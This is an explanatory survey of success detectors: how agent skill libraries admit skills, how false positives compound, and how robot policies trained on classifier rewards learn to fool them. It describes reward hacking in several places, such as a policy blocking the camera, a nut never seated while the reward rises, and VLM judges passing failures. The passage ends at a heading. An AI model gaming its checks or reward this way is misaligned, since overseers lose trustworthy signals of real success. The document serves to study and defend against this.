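# Success detectors as gatekeepers for an agent's skill library

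## What does a success detector decide when an agent stores a skill?

A skill library is a persistent collection of behaviours, called skills, that an artificial agent builds up as it works and draws on for new tasks. A skill may be a robot policy (a neural network that turns camera images into movements), a program, or a set of written instructions that the agent reads before it acts. Agents can easily produce candidate skills, but many don't work. A library therefore needs a success detector, which is any procedure for deciding whether an attempt accomplished the task. The admission gate is the step that admits or rejects each candidate.

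Packaging behaviour for reuse is an older idea than language models. Reinforcement learning has had "options" since 1999, which are policies with rules for where they may start and when they stop. The newer libraries hold programs and documents that an agent can read, edit and pass to other agents. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on such libraries, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026. According to Li, someone outside supplies an ordinary tool, whereas the agent itself proposes, revises and stores a skill. Li considers the boundary between candidates and admitted skills the most important in the whole process, and calls verification "the selection mechanism that turns skill generation into library learning."

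### From an attempt to a stored skill

The process is a loop of attempt, judgment, storage, retrieval and reuse. In a simulated household task from *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to drive up to a table and pick up a radio. It finds the radio but repeatedly fails to approach it. The coding agent that wrote the robot's program reads the execution record and sees that the camera routines worked but the navigation planner kept returning errors, because the target position was within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, where the robot's collision buffer prevents it from standing. The agent rewrites the program to try approaches from several angles, and the robot picks up the radio.

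The library stores the repair as a general rule that doesn't mention radios: when planning errors recur near the edge of an obstacle, try other directions of approach. Before the rule is stored, a fresh agent receives it as a proposed skill and attempts the original task independently from several starting arrangements. A coordinator adds the skill only if this second agent reproduces the success. Agents working on other tasks then read the entry as guidance.

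*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used the same loop for game programs. Its Minecraft agent writes a program, such as one for crafting a stone shovel, runs it, and stores it once a language model confirms the result. The agent later retrieves the five most relevant programs to build larger ones.

In both cases the verdict is about an attempt that has already happened, but a stored skill is useful only if it works again elsewhere. A grasp can succeed because the object happened to lie at a convenient angle. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, distinguishes between acceptance rules on this basis. Some mainly assess the attempt itself, using a model's judgment, the simulator's internal state or a person's approval. Others assess whether the candidate is ready for reuse, by comparing it with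 the current skill from starting conditions not used to develop it, or by checking its scope and recovery behaviour.

Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptic*, point to such a gap in ASPIRE's rule. A second agent may reproduce a repair even though the program it came from performs poorly on the task. Their gate keeps the reproduction step and also requires the source program to succeed from at least 8 of 15 starting arrangements. This requirement is still modest, since a program can meet it while failing from the other seven.

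The detector judges whether an attempt succeeded, and the gate treats that judgment as evidence of whether the skill is sound. A false positive can therefore be either a failed attempt that the detector judged a success or a faulty skill that the gate let in (a false admission). A false negative can be either a successful attempt that the detector judged a failure or a sound skill that the gate kept out.

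### Reward, stopping rule, admission gate

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists several ways robotics already uses verdicts from vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The verdicts reward a policy in training, filter its data, rank competing policies and trigger retries, and the systems that use them typically treat them as ground truth. For skill libraries, it matters whether a verdict serves as a reward, a stopping rule or a gate, because a mistake persists for a different length of time in each role.

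When the verdict is used as a reward, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to get positive verdicts more often. An isolated mistake does limited harm because it is one signal among thousands, and later correct verdicts offset it. A consistent mistake is much worse because training favours whatever earns the reward. Some robot policies have learned to earn it without doing the task, which is called exploitation.

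When the detector's verdict serves as a stopping rule, the agent stops retrying once an attempt passes. A false positive therefore makes it stop on a failed attempt. Allowing more retries does not solve this problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) derives an upper limit on accuracy for any agent that resamples until a checker passes its answer, and the checker's false positives determine that limit. However, the error does not carry over to the next task.

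One positive verdict at an admission gate is enough to change the agent's later behavior. Li and colleagues note that ASPIRE's verifier checks an entry only once, on admission, and that neither ASPIRE nor Voyager has a step for removing entries. A wrongly admitted skill can therefore affect the agent every time it retrieves that skill, and where programs call other programs, the skill can also become part of newer ones.

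Sun and colleagues report a case in which a stored error affected a later task. A simulated gripper closed on air beside a drawer handle, and the robot's software reported the closure as complete. The agent concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked. The coordinating agent then used that conclusion to end a second task involving the same drawer, even though it had attempts left. The original error was a misdiagnosed failure rather than a failure passed as a success, but both kinds of error reach later tasks in the same way.

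Some systems retire skills that keep failing, but the judge that detects those failures is often the same one that admitted the skill. *The Blind Curator* (2026) argues that a biased judge can silently disable retirement altogether. Skills admitted by mistake would then stay in the library.

A single verdict can also serve two of these functions at once. In Voyager, the language model's approval both ends the retries and admits the program to the library, so the library always receives the first version the model approved, which may not be the first version that worked.

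### Classifiers, critics and signals from the environment

Success classifiers and critics are two kinds of judge that recur in the literature. A success classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of success and failure, usually images or video, and is the traditional choice in robot learning. A critic is a language model prompted to judge whether an attempt succeeded, often the same model that made the attempt. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), for instance, a language model writes a skill when it judges from a program's outcome that the program achieved its intent, and no independent test checks that judgment.

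An environment signal is evidence that comes from the world or from a program running in it, such as a sensor reading, a database state or a test result. Lifelong Robot Library Learning, one of the systems that Li and colleagues review, stores an experience only if success-checking code passes when run on the simulator's state. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes RAX, a system that tests each skill on a physical robot before storing it. With that library, a mobile robot reused four skills in a six-stage tidying task.

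These categories overlap in practice. A critic may base its judgment on the game's own inventory listing, which is an environment signal passed through a language model. An environment signal is also not enough by itself, because somebody has to define what counts as success. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction had left out or that the checking code contradicted. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists formal proof and human review as further options, alongside sandboxed tests and language-model judges.

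### Error rates and what they leave out

To count a detector's errors, we need a reference check, which is a measure of success that people trust more than the detector, such as careful human labels. The false positive rate is the fraction of failures, as judged by this check, that the detector passes, and the false negative rate is the fraction of successes that it rejects. Precision is the fraction of the detector's passes that are successes.

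The false positive rate, which is the share of bad candidates that a detector accepts, is easy to confuse with the shortfall in precision, which is the share of accepted candidates that are bad. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (2026) ran 90 known-bad candidates through a gate, which rejected 81, sent 7 to review and promoted 2, for a false positive rate of 2.2%. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 simulated robot episodes already flagged as successes on each of two tasks, and found that 238 were false on an object-transfer task and 159 on an insertion task. The paper calls the resulting figures of 47.6% and 31.8% "false-success rates", which sounds like false positive rates, but they are shortfalls in precision, so comparing them with the 2.2% doesn't show which detector is better.

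For a skill library, the error measure that matters most is the faulty share, the fraction of admitted skills that are faulty at the time of admission, because later tasks can use only admitted skills. One can calculate it from the detector's error rates and the fraction of candidate skills that are faulty.

Suppose an agent produces N candidates, of which a fraction p are sound. Let t be the rate at which sound candidates pass and a the rate at which faulty ones pass. Then a is the false positive rate, and the false negative rate is 1 − t. The gate admits pN × t sound skills and (1 − p)N × a faulty ones. Divide the faulty admissions by all admissions, and N cancels:

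faulty share = (1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + pt)

Precision is one minus this quantity.

A detector with t = 0.9 and a = 0.1 accepts 90% of sound candidates and 10% of faulty ones. If 40 of 100 candidates are sound, it admits 36 sound skills and 6 faulty ones, so one in seven of the new skills is faulty. If only 10 of the 100 are sound, the same detector admits 9 sound skills and 9 faulty ones, so half of the new skills are faulty.

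The difference between those two cases comes entirely from p. The detector is the same in both, so it would get the same score on a fixed set of labelled attempts.

Among candidates, the odds of faulty to sound are (1 − p)/p. The gate multiplies those odds by a/t, here one ninth, whatever the mix of candidates. Odds of 60 to 40 become 6 to 36, and odds of 90 to 10 become 9 to 9. To bring the second library back to one faulty skill in seven with t unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.7%. Raising t instead would barely help, since even a detector that passed every sound candidate would leave a faulty share of 47%. False rejections deprive the agent of useful skills and make it repeat work, but they have little effect on the share of stored skills that are faulty.

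The value a = 0.1 is close to a rate reported in *EvoSpatial* (2026), which describes a system for agents that reason about space. A language-model judge in that paper accepted 9% of unsupported applications of skills and agreed with human judgments on 84% of the skill cases. An unsupported application is not quite the same as a faulty skill, so the comparison is only approximate.

Judging robot video appears to be harder. Navasardyan and colleagues score detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − a, so guessing scores 0.50 regardless of how many attempts failed. Their best detector averaged 0.77. Suppose it misjudged sound and faulty skills at the same rate (t = 0.77, a = 0.23). If 40 of 100 candidates were sound, about 14 of the 45 skills admitted would be faulty. If only 10 were sound, about 21 of 28 would be. Assuming equal error rates probably understates the share of faulty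 admissions, because the same study found a bias toward predicting success when the evidence was ambiguous.

### Harder tasks, worse admissions

On harder tasks fewer attempts succeed, so p falls, and a larger share of the skills that the same detector admits to the library are faulty. This is a problem for agents such as Voyager that follow a curriculum of progressively harder tasks. Unless the agent's competence keeps pace with the difficulty, its later skills will be less reliable than its earlier ones, even if the detector doesn't change.

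Mathematics provides direct evidence of the pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in the special case where every correct answer passes. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before its answers included both a pass and a fail, then had human experts re-grade a sample of the passed answers. The experts found that 28% were wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Two language models that graded answers from the same groups also found more errors on harder problems, but far fewer overall. One marked 6.7% of the answers wrong in the easiest group and 12.6% in the hardest. These answers were being selected for training data rather than for a skill library, but the selection step is the same.

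A detector's precision therefore depends on the agent it judges as well as on the detector itself. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the difference in precision between two verifiers in its results may be partly due to a difference in how often the models they judged were right. A detector that has high precision with a strong agent may have low precision with a weak one.

The value of p for real skill libraries is not well established, and it depends on what counts as sound. If a sound skill must improve on having no skill, p could be low. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) cites a benchmark of software-engineering skills that found no significant effect for 92 of 98. With only ten paired runs per skill, that test would miss many modest benefits, so it does not show that the 92 skills were useless. It does suggest that a gate should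 not be designed on the assumption that most candidates are good. The paper therefore proposes that a registry limit the expected share of false admissions among all admissions, not just the error rate of each exam.

The formula also holds a and t constant, which may make the gate look more reliable than it is. It assumes that each candidate is tested only once. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, a gate that controlled errors only for each separate exam admitted a useless skill 42.4% of the time when its author could submit it 20 times. The formula also assumes that failures on hard tasks are no more likely to look like successes than failures on easy ones, and that the agent is not learning to produce attempts that pass. Direct measurement would show how much these assumptions matter, but Li and colleagues found no study that tracks the changes accepted by a complete loop of generation,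 judging and admission and counts how many later fail an independent check.

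## How did robot policies learn to fool their success classifiers?

A detector's false positive rate can rise during training when its output is the reward. Roboticists ran into this problem when they replaced sensors with image classifiers.

### From sensors to classifiers

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward, so laboratories have often added equipment to measure whether its attempts worked. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) list a motion sensor on a door handle, motion-capture markers on an object, scales underneath objects, and a second robot arm that holds the object so that the gripper's position reveals where the object is. Each new task needs its own equipment, and rope and cloth are especially awkward because every part of the object needs a sensor. Most of the equipment stays in the laboratory, so the robot can't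 continue learning once it is in use. A simulator provides the exact state of every object, but an accurate simulator is hard to build.

Hand-written checks on the robot's own position avoid the extra equipment, but a robot can pass them without completing the task. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to drape a cloth over a box, using a reward based on the distance between its gripper and a target position. The robot learned to move its gripper straight to the target without draping the cloth.

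People can often tell from a photograph whether a task succeeded, even when they couldn't write a program to check it. But one training run produces tens of thousands of images, too many for people to label. A success classifier learns from a small number of human labels and labels the rest. It can also represent goals that a single target image can't. In one task from the same paper, a robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, so the classifier's examples showed the book in different slots. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot.

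### How a classifier becomes a reward

The basic method has two steps. First, a person collects images and labels each one as a success or a failure, and a neural network g learns to predict the labels. For any new state s, which here means a camera image, g outputs a probability that the task has succeeded. Second, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy with the reward

r(s) = log p(success | s)

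The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability of success, so it is 0 when the classifier is certain and falls as the probability does. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 give rewards of about −0.01, −0.69 and −4.6. The logarithm helps because the score often rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, which gives the policy some guidance before its first success. But the output of a neural network tends to jump abruptly between "failure" and "success", which removes that guidance. Singh and colleagues therefore also trained their classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, which smoothed its output.

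The second step is weak because the classifier learned from images that a person chose, and its output on very different images is largely unconstrained. Suppose a robot is learning to push a mug onto a coaster. When the mug is halfway onto the coaster, the classifier gives a success probability of 0.6 and the reward is −0.51. When the arm blocks the camera's view of the coaster, which never happened in the labelled images, the classifier happens to give 0.98 and the reward is −0.02, so training favours blocking the camera.

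Even rare errors can teach a policy to fool its classifier. A classifier that wrongly passes one unfamiliar image in a thousand would score very well in an ordinary test, but it would pass about 20 such images in a run of 20,000 states, and the learning algorithm would reinforce the actions that led to each one. As the policy returns to those states more often, they make up a larger share of what the classifier judges, so its false positive rate on the policy's behaviour rises even though the classifier has not changed.

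An admission gate that uses the same classifier as training gives no protection, because training has already selected the policy for passing it. According to Singh and colleagues, how much a policy exploits the classifier depends strongly on the negative examples, and the basic method can avoid exploitation only if those examples cover the entire state space. Nobody can collect that many images for an open-ended task, so researchers looked for ways to find the negatives that matter.

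### Using the policy's own states as negatives

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method called VICE, in which the user supplies only examples of the desired outcome. VICE labels every state the policy visits as a negative example and keeps updating the classifier during training. If the policy finds a state that wrongly scores highly, that state soon appears many times among the negatives and its score falls. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the policy is the generator and the success classifier is the discriminator.

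An obvious worry is that VICE also labels real successes as negatives once the policy starts to succeed. A little algebra shows why this need not ruin the classifier. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Its best possible output is then

p(success | s) = d_goal(s) / (d_goal(s) + d_policy(s))

where d_goal(s) is how often state s occurs among the user's examples and d_policy(s) is how often it occurs among the policy's states. A state that merely fools the classifier doesn't occur among the user's examples, so its score goes to 0. A real success occurs in both sets. If it is equally common in both, its score is 0.5, which is still far better than the exploit's.

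The score of a real success would still fall as the policy reached it more often. VICE corrects for this by putting the policy's own behaviour into the formula. Its classifier has the form

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The reward is f rather than D. When training converges, f equals the log probability of success, so frequent success no longer lowers the reward.

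Before convergence, the mislabelled successes can harm learning. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured this in a closely related method that learns from full demonstrations. Their agent followed instructions such as "go to the yellow key" in a simulated grid world. As the agent improved, the classifier had to separate its successful attempts from equally successful demonstrations, which it could do only by using irrelevant quirks of the demonstrations. The ordinary method solved none of the four levels. When the researchers used the simulator's true reward to remove successful attempts from the negatives, the agent needed at most a tenth as much experience. The experiment did not test VICE, but VICE labels its data in the same way.

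A real robot has no true reward to filter the negatives, so Żołna and colleagues made safe negatives by pairing a recorded attempt with a different instruction, which it almost certainly did not satisfy. But the classifier then no longer trains on the agent's attempts under their original instructions, so the agent may again find errors to exploit. The researchers added more classifiers to discourage that. Training on the agent's own attempts would suppress false positives but create false negatives.

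VICE also needed too much data for most physical robots. Singh and colleagues put its usual requirements at around 50,000 example images for image-based tasks and millions of steps of experience. They reduced the amount of experience needed by letting VICE learn from stored experience as well as from the latest attempts, and they relied on a person's help to reduce the number of example images.

### Asking a person about the highest scores

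Their method, called active queries, shows the user one image at fixed intervals. It chooses the state with the highest predicted probability of success among those visited since the last query. The user says whether the image shows a success, and the classifier trains on the answer.

Singh and colleagues found that the usual active learning strategy, which requests labels for the examples on which the classifier is least certain, worked poorly here. Those labels tend to improve overall accuracy, but the policy exploits false positives, which occur only among states that the classifier scores as successes. Those are also the states the policy is learning to reach. Labeling a failure that the classifier scored at 0.99 therefore removes an error that is misleading the policy, while labeling an uncertain image scored at 0.5 may improve the classifier without doing so.

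When the queries are combined with VICE, their main role becomes supplying new examples of success, while VICE suppresses the exploits. If the user answers "yes", the image is added to the positive examples, but a "no" changes nothing because VICE already treats that state as a negative.

Singh and colleagues compared four methods on a real robot arm that saw only camera images. The tasks were to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and place a book on a shelf. Each task started with 80 images of success. The methods that used queries made 25 for pushing, 50 for draping and 75 for the bookshelf, or 0.2% to 0.4% of the steps in each run. Training took between one and a half and four hours. The success rates below are averages over 10 trials.

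| Method | Pushing | Draping | Bookshelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE alone | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Active queries alone | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE with active queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two partial methods failed on different tasks, so neither is simply a weaker version of the other. With only 10 trials, the percentages are imprecise. A policy with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 10 trials in about one of every 18 evaluations. But that imprecision can't explain the difference between 0% and 100% on all three tasks.

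Exploitation may not have caused all of the difference. The experiment measured whether the final policy did the task, not how often the classifier passed failures. A policy can also fail because its reward gives too little guidance, and the paper's simulated experiments suggest that this matters. On a door-opening task, the basic classifier failed in four of its five runs, and so did a reward that was always correct but came only on success. A perfectly accurate reward can't be exploited in this way, so its failures must have had another cause. The combined method reached nearly 100% on that task, so some of its advantage probably came from smoother guidance rather than resistance to exploitation.

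### Why false positives do more damage

Active queries check only for false positives, which makes sense if false positives do more harm than false negatives. Lin and colleagues tested whether they do by adding errors to an otherwise correct reward while a simulated robot arm learned to move its hand to a target position. They randomly flipped some negative rewards to positive in one version and some positive rewards to negative in the other. The arm still learned the task at a very high false negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose.

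They argue that a false positive gives the agent a reason to return to a state that doesn't accomplish the task, while a false negative only withholds a reward. If the agent still gets rewards for other successful states, it can learn the task, although more slowly and perhaps less well. This argument depends on the agent getting some correct rewards, so a detector that rejected every success would be useless.

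Base rates probably explain part of the result too. Suppose an untrained arm visits 1,000 states, of which 20 are successes. Flipping 10% of the negative rewards creates 98 false rewards, nearly five times the number of real ones, while flipping 10% of the positive rewards removes only two. For the same reason, a skill library fills with faulty skills when most candidates are bad.

The experiment may understate the danger from a real classifier. Lin and colleagues flipped rewards at random, so a failing state that earned a reward once would usually not earn it the next time. With rewards of +1 and −1, flipping a fraction p of the rewards for only successes or only failures shrinks the average gap between the two from 2 to 2(1 − p). Success still has the higher average, so a policy can learn the right behaviour with enough experience. A real classifier usually repeats its mistakes in the same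 states, so more experience reinforces the wrong behaviour.

Based on this finding, Lin and colleagues designed a reward with no false positives. The robot gets a positive reward only if its current image exactly matches the goal image. Real camera images would almost never match exactly, so the method relabels past experience by taking an image the robot did reach and training the policy as if that image had been the goal. About 45% of the training examples get a positive reward this way. The method also discards negative rewards for states that the agent's own value estimates put very near the goal, since those rewards are likely to be false negatives.

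If the quickest route to any acceptable outcome takes t steps, and moving between two acceptable outcomes takes at most d steps, the best policy under the strict reward needs at most t + d steps. In a simulated rope-pushing task, this reward did nearly as well as one based on the rope's true position. Three alternatives that scored images with learned representations did not reach reasonable accuracy, which Lin and colleagues attribute to agents exploiting errors in those scores. However, exact matching needs a picture of the goal, so it can't express an instruction such as "put the book in any empty slot".

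*Robometer* (2026) found the same pattern with a learned reward model, RoboReward, which often gave high scores to a robot doing the wrong task. In one multi-stage experiment, training with RoboReward did not improve the original policy. This asymmetry between the two kinds of error may not hold in language-model training.

### One detector for twelve tasks

The systems so far each used one classifier to teach one behaviour. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) used a single detector for 12 tasks, which is closer to what a skill library needs. Over 16 months, seven robot arms made about 800,000 recorded attempts at lifting particular plastic foods and placing objects on a divided plate. After each attempt, the detector used the final images to label each task as accomplished or not, giving it a reward of 1 or 0.

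The system used these verdicts to share experience between tasks. If a robot was told to lift anything and lifted a sausage, the attempt also counted as a success for "lift the sausage" and a failure for "lift the carrot". This helped the rarer tasks a lot. A policy trained only on sausage lifting succeeded 3% of the time, while the shared system reached 39% with the same successful sausage attempts. Kalashnikov and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the many failures from other tasks, which often showed the robot grasping the wrong object.

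Sharing also means that one wrong classification can affect several behaviours. If the detector classifies a lifted carrot as a banana, the banana task gains a false success and the policy learns to pick up carrots when told to pick up bananas. Kalashnikov and colleagues therefore measured false positives both on failed attempts at the task itself and on the outcomes of other tasks. They tested the detector on images from a robot whose data they had excluded from training, which is a harder test than a random sample from familiar robots.

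On attempts at the task itself, the detector had false positive rates of 0% to 2% and false negative rates of 0% to 10%. It did worse on outcomes from other tasks, where the false positive rate reached 9% for lifting the milk and 8% for placing an object in the top-left section of the plate. These two tasks had relatively few successful examples.

Even the lower error rates were less reassuring for tasks with few successes. In the test data for lifting the bottle, 430 images showed successes and 6,042 showed failures. The detector missed 5% of the successes and passed 1% of the failures, so it would have accepted about 409 successes and 60 failures, making around 13% of its positive verdicts wrong. Because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages, that share could be from about 7% to 18%. For "lift anything", where successes made up 46% of the images, a false positive rate of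 2% would make only about 2% of the positive verdicts wrong.

The low error rates took considerable work:

- People recorded videos of success and failure in pairs, such as an object on a plate and the same object just beside it. They changed the lighting, objects and background between pairs so that the detector could not rely on irrelevant details.
- As the robots practised, people kept labelling images from situations in which the detector was inaccurate, and retrained it. They labelled about 5,000 images per task in total.
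- The detector looked at each outcome through three cameras. With one camera, even people often couldn't tell whether the task had succeeded.
- Simple logic supplied extra labels, since a lifted carrot is also a success for "lift anything" and a failure for "lift the banana".

The published rates describe the detector after all this work, so they don't show how much each measure contributed. The continued labelling resembles active queries because it corrects the detector on states the robots found themselves. The policies also trained on recorded attempts, so they could not find new errors in the detector while learning. An exploit would show up when the robots next collected data, so people could label it before the next round.

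The system also relabelled each attempt only for related tasks, so data from lifting attempts was used only for lifting tasks. This gave an average success rate of 58%, compared with 35% when every attempt was used for all twelve tasks. Sharing everything did worse mainly because thousands of irrelevant failures outnumbered the informative ones for each task, rather than because of detector error.

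### Near-miss negatives and frozen classifiers

Recent systems that train a robot on a single task have largely returned to the basic method, but with much better negative examples. The SERL software, released in 2024, let users choose among a hand-written reward, a classifier trained on fixed examples, and VICE. Its cable-routing and object-moving policies used classifiers and succeeded in all 100 test trials.

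Its successor, HIL-SERL, used a fixed classifier by default. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically collected 200 positive and 1,000 negative images by steering the robot by hand, which took about five minutes. If the classifier made mistakes, they added examples of the false positives and false negatives. The finished classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate. But a classifier that always answered "failure" would score 83% on the same mix of images, and one with 95% accuracy could still have a false positive rate of up to 6%. The resulting policies nevertheless reached a 100% success rate on tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf.

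*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) describes the current version of this recipe in more detail. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of four insertion tasks, with about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. The negatives deliberately included near misses: parts only partly inserted, parts sitting unevenly, and a memory card touching the wrong slot. The researchers froze the classifier before training the policy. The policy got a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeded 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

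Near misses matter because the robot spends so much time near the goal. An attempt in PAKT can last 150 steps, and the classifier checks an image at every step. If it wrongly passed 1% of failing images and its errors were independent, an attempt that never succeeded would still have a 78% chance of earning a reward. Errors on consecutive images are not independent, so the actual chance would probably be lower, but the classifier still needs a very low false positive rate on the images that look most like success. The high threshold of 0.85 helps, and the fixed reward of 1 removes any incentive to push the score above that. A failing image that scores above the threshold still earns as much as a real success.

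The final PAKT policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials. Johannsmeier and Narang argue that the near misses made the reward considerably more reliable. But their experiments compared controllers and ways of guiding the robot and did not include a classifier trained without near misses, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

A frozen classifier has the same basic weakness as the one that scored 0% in 2019. The rest of the training probably explains much of why it now works. In PAKT, the robot already holds the part when an attempt begins, and its starting position varies by only two centimetres in each direction. The policy learns partly from 20 human demonstrations, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. This keeps the robot close to situations the classifier has seen. Covering the entire state space with negatives is impossible in general, but much more feasible around a single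 slot on a circuit board.

This approach is harder to apply to a growing skill library because each new skill needs its own labelled images and someone who can anticipate its near misses. A general vision-language model could instead judge new tasks from a written instruction, but it also makes errors that a policy can exploit. In a drawer-opening task, *CriticHack* (2026) found that training on learned visual rewards made the robot succeed more often but also open the wrong drawer more often.

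## Can today's vision-language success detectors be trusted under optimization?

General vision-language models have become much better at judging recorded attempts, but testing them on recordings doesn't show what happens when a policy trains on their judgments.

### Success as a yes-or-no question

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as answering yes-or-no questions about short video clips, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They called this format SuccessVQA. To make training data, people watched recorded attempts and marked the frame where the task succeeded. The researchers cut the recordings into eight-frame clips, labelled each clip "yes" if it ended in success, and fine-tuned Flamingo, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, to answer the questions.

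"Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors" tests Flamingo in three domains: a simulated house where agents follow typed instructions, a real robot arm that inserts and removes gears, and first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs. In the first two, it compares Flamingo with detectors that other teams designed for that domain alone.

In the simulated house, both detectors had a balanced accuracy above 80% on familiar tasks. On tasks absent from training, the specialised detector fell to 49.9%, no better than guessing, and Flamingo fell to 59.3%. People score only about 88% on the same measure because they sometimes disagree with each other.

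Changes in appearance affected Flamingo less than the specialised gear detectors. The specialised detectors scored 97% to 99% with the usual camera, but three of the six dropped to within four points of guessing when the researchers switched to a camera behind the basket. Flamingo started lower, at 82% to 96%, and lost at most eight points. Extra objects in the basket made little difference to its scores. But on the first-person videos, it scored 99% on the clips it had trained on and only 62% on new videos.

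Flamingo's accuracy was close to chance without fine-tuning, so in 2023 a "general" detector still needed thousands of labelled examples from its own domain. Developers now offer success detection as a standard feature of general models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans for robots and checks from live video whether a job such as tightening a light bulb is finished. On a related test, which sorts video frames into five levels of progress, the model was right 57.4% of the time.

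### Accuracy on recorded attempts in 2026

FailBench is the broadest test of these detectors so far. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, twelve real and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In most of the others, someone made the mistake on purpose or edited a recording of a success. They tested 13 detectors: six general-purpose models, two models trained for robot work, and five built to detect robot failures.

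The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, and Gemma-4-31B, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 0.75. The five purpose-built detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Each scored below the general model it was fine-tuned from, though two did so by a negligible margin. Training on one collection of robot failures apparently doesn't carry over to others.

Scores vary widely between the sources behind these averages. Gemma reached 0.95 on one set of staged grasping and positioning errors. On assembly of small parts, no detector exceeded 0.60 and the average was 0.52. Navasardyan and colleagues think this is because a viewer can easily tell which object moved, but whether a peg is fully seated may depend on a few dozen pixels. They base this on reading a sample of errors and did not label every failure by type.

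The detectors also err in different directions. General-purpose models tend to judge failed attempts as successful. Gemma's written reasoning on one failed stacking attempt ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." On a set of 30 kitchen attempts that all failed, Gemini 3 Flash caught 40% of the failures in one run and 57% in a second run with more deterministic settings, while the reward model RoboReward-8B caught none.

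Two of the purpose-built detectors output "failure" almost regardless of the video. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, labeled all 30 failures in its own source as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its published accuracy is 80.6%, but a detector that always output "failure" would have scored 79.7% on the same test, because 79.7% of the attempts were failures.

Simple remedies helped a little. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, but the vote scored only 0.55 on assembly.

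Newer models do better on some of this material. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned an open model on 52,598 recorded attempts and compared it with several models from late 2026. The first column below covers 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm that also appears in the training data. The second covers 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups not included in the robot-specific training.

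| Detector | SO-101 arm | Unseen labs and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Its starting model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Robometer-4B | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because RoboJev and its starting model received ten frames plus final views from other cameras, while the GPT and Claude models received four frames. Still, the high scores on the SO-101 probably reflect real progress. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 71% on FailBench's sample from the same collection, although that sample used one of the seven policies.

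RoboJev's 95.2% comes from a limited test. The recordings come from the same physical setup as some of its training data, and 188 of the 268 show tasks it had trained on. On the other 80 it scored 92.5%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored about 96%. On robots other than the SO-101, it did slightly worse than its base model. Chen also had a person label 200 videos from public robot datasets, and that person couldn't tell the outcome in 65 of them.

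The biggest gap in these tests is that no policy had been trained using RoboJev's output as its reward. Chen has not measured how RoboJev affects policy learning and warns that a controller could exploit errors in the reward.

### From judging recordings to training on the verdicts

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows the plainest kind of exploitation. It trained a policy to assemble a nut, with a general vision-language model's success labels as the only reward. The model often labeled attempts successful before the nut was in place. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, which anyone measuring true success would notice immediately.

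Developers of reward models have tried to prevent such errors with better training data. RoboReward scores recordings from 1 to 5, and its developers simulated failures by pairing recordings with instructions that the robot had not followed. *Robometer* describes a model that learns from over a million recordings by comparing them in pairs. In some pairs, one attempt at a task is better than the other. In others, one recording matches the instruction and the other shows a different task, and the model learns to score the mismatched recording as zero progress. A third kind pairs a successful recording with a copy that partly runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work.

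This worked well in the developers' own trials. Training with Robometer's rewards raised a real robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. Robometer also separated matching from mismatched instructions more clearly than its competitors, so it seemed that it would not reward a robot for handling the wrong object.

### The wrong drawer

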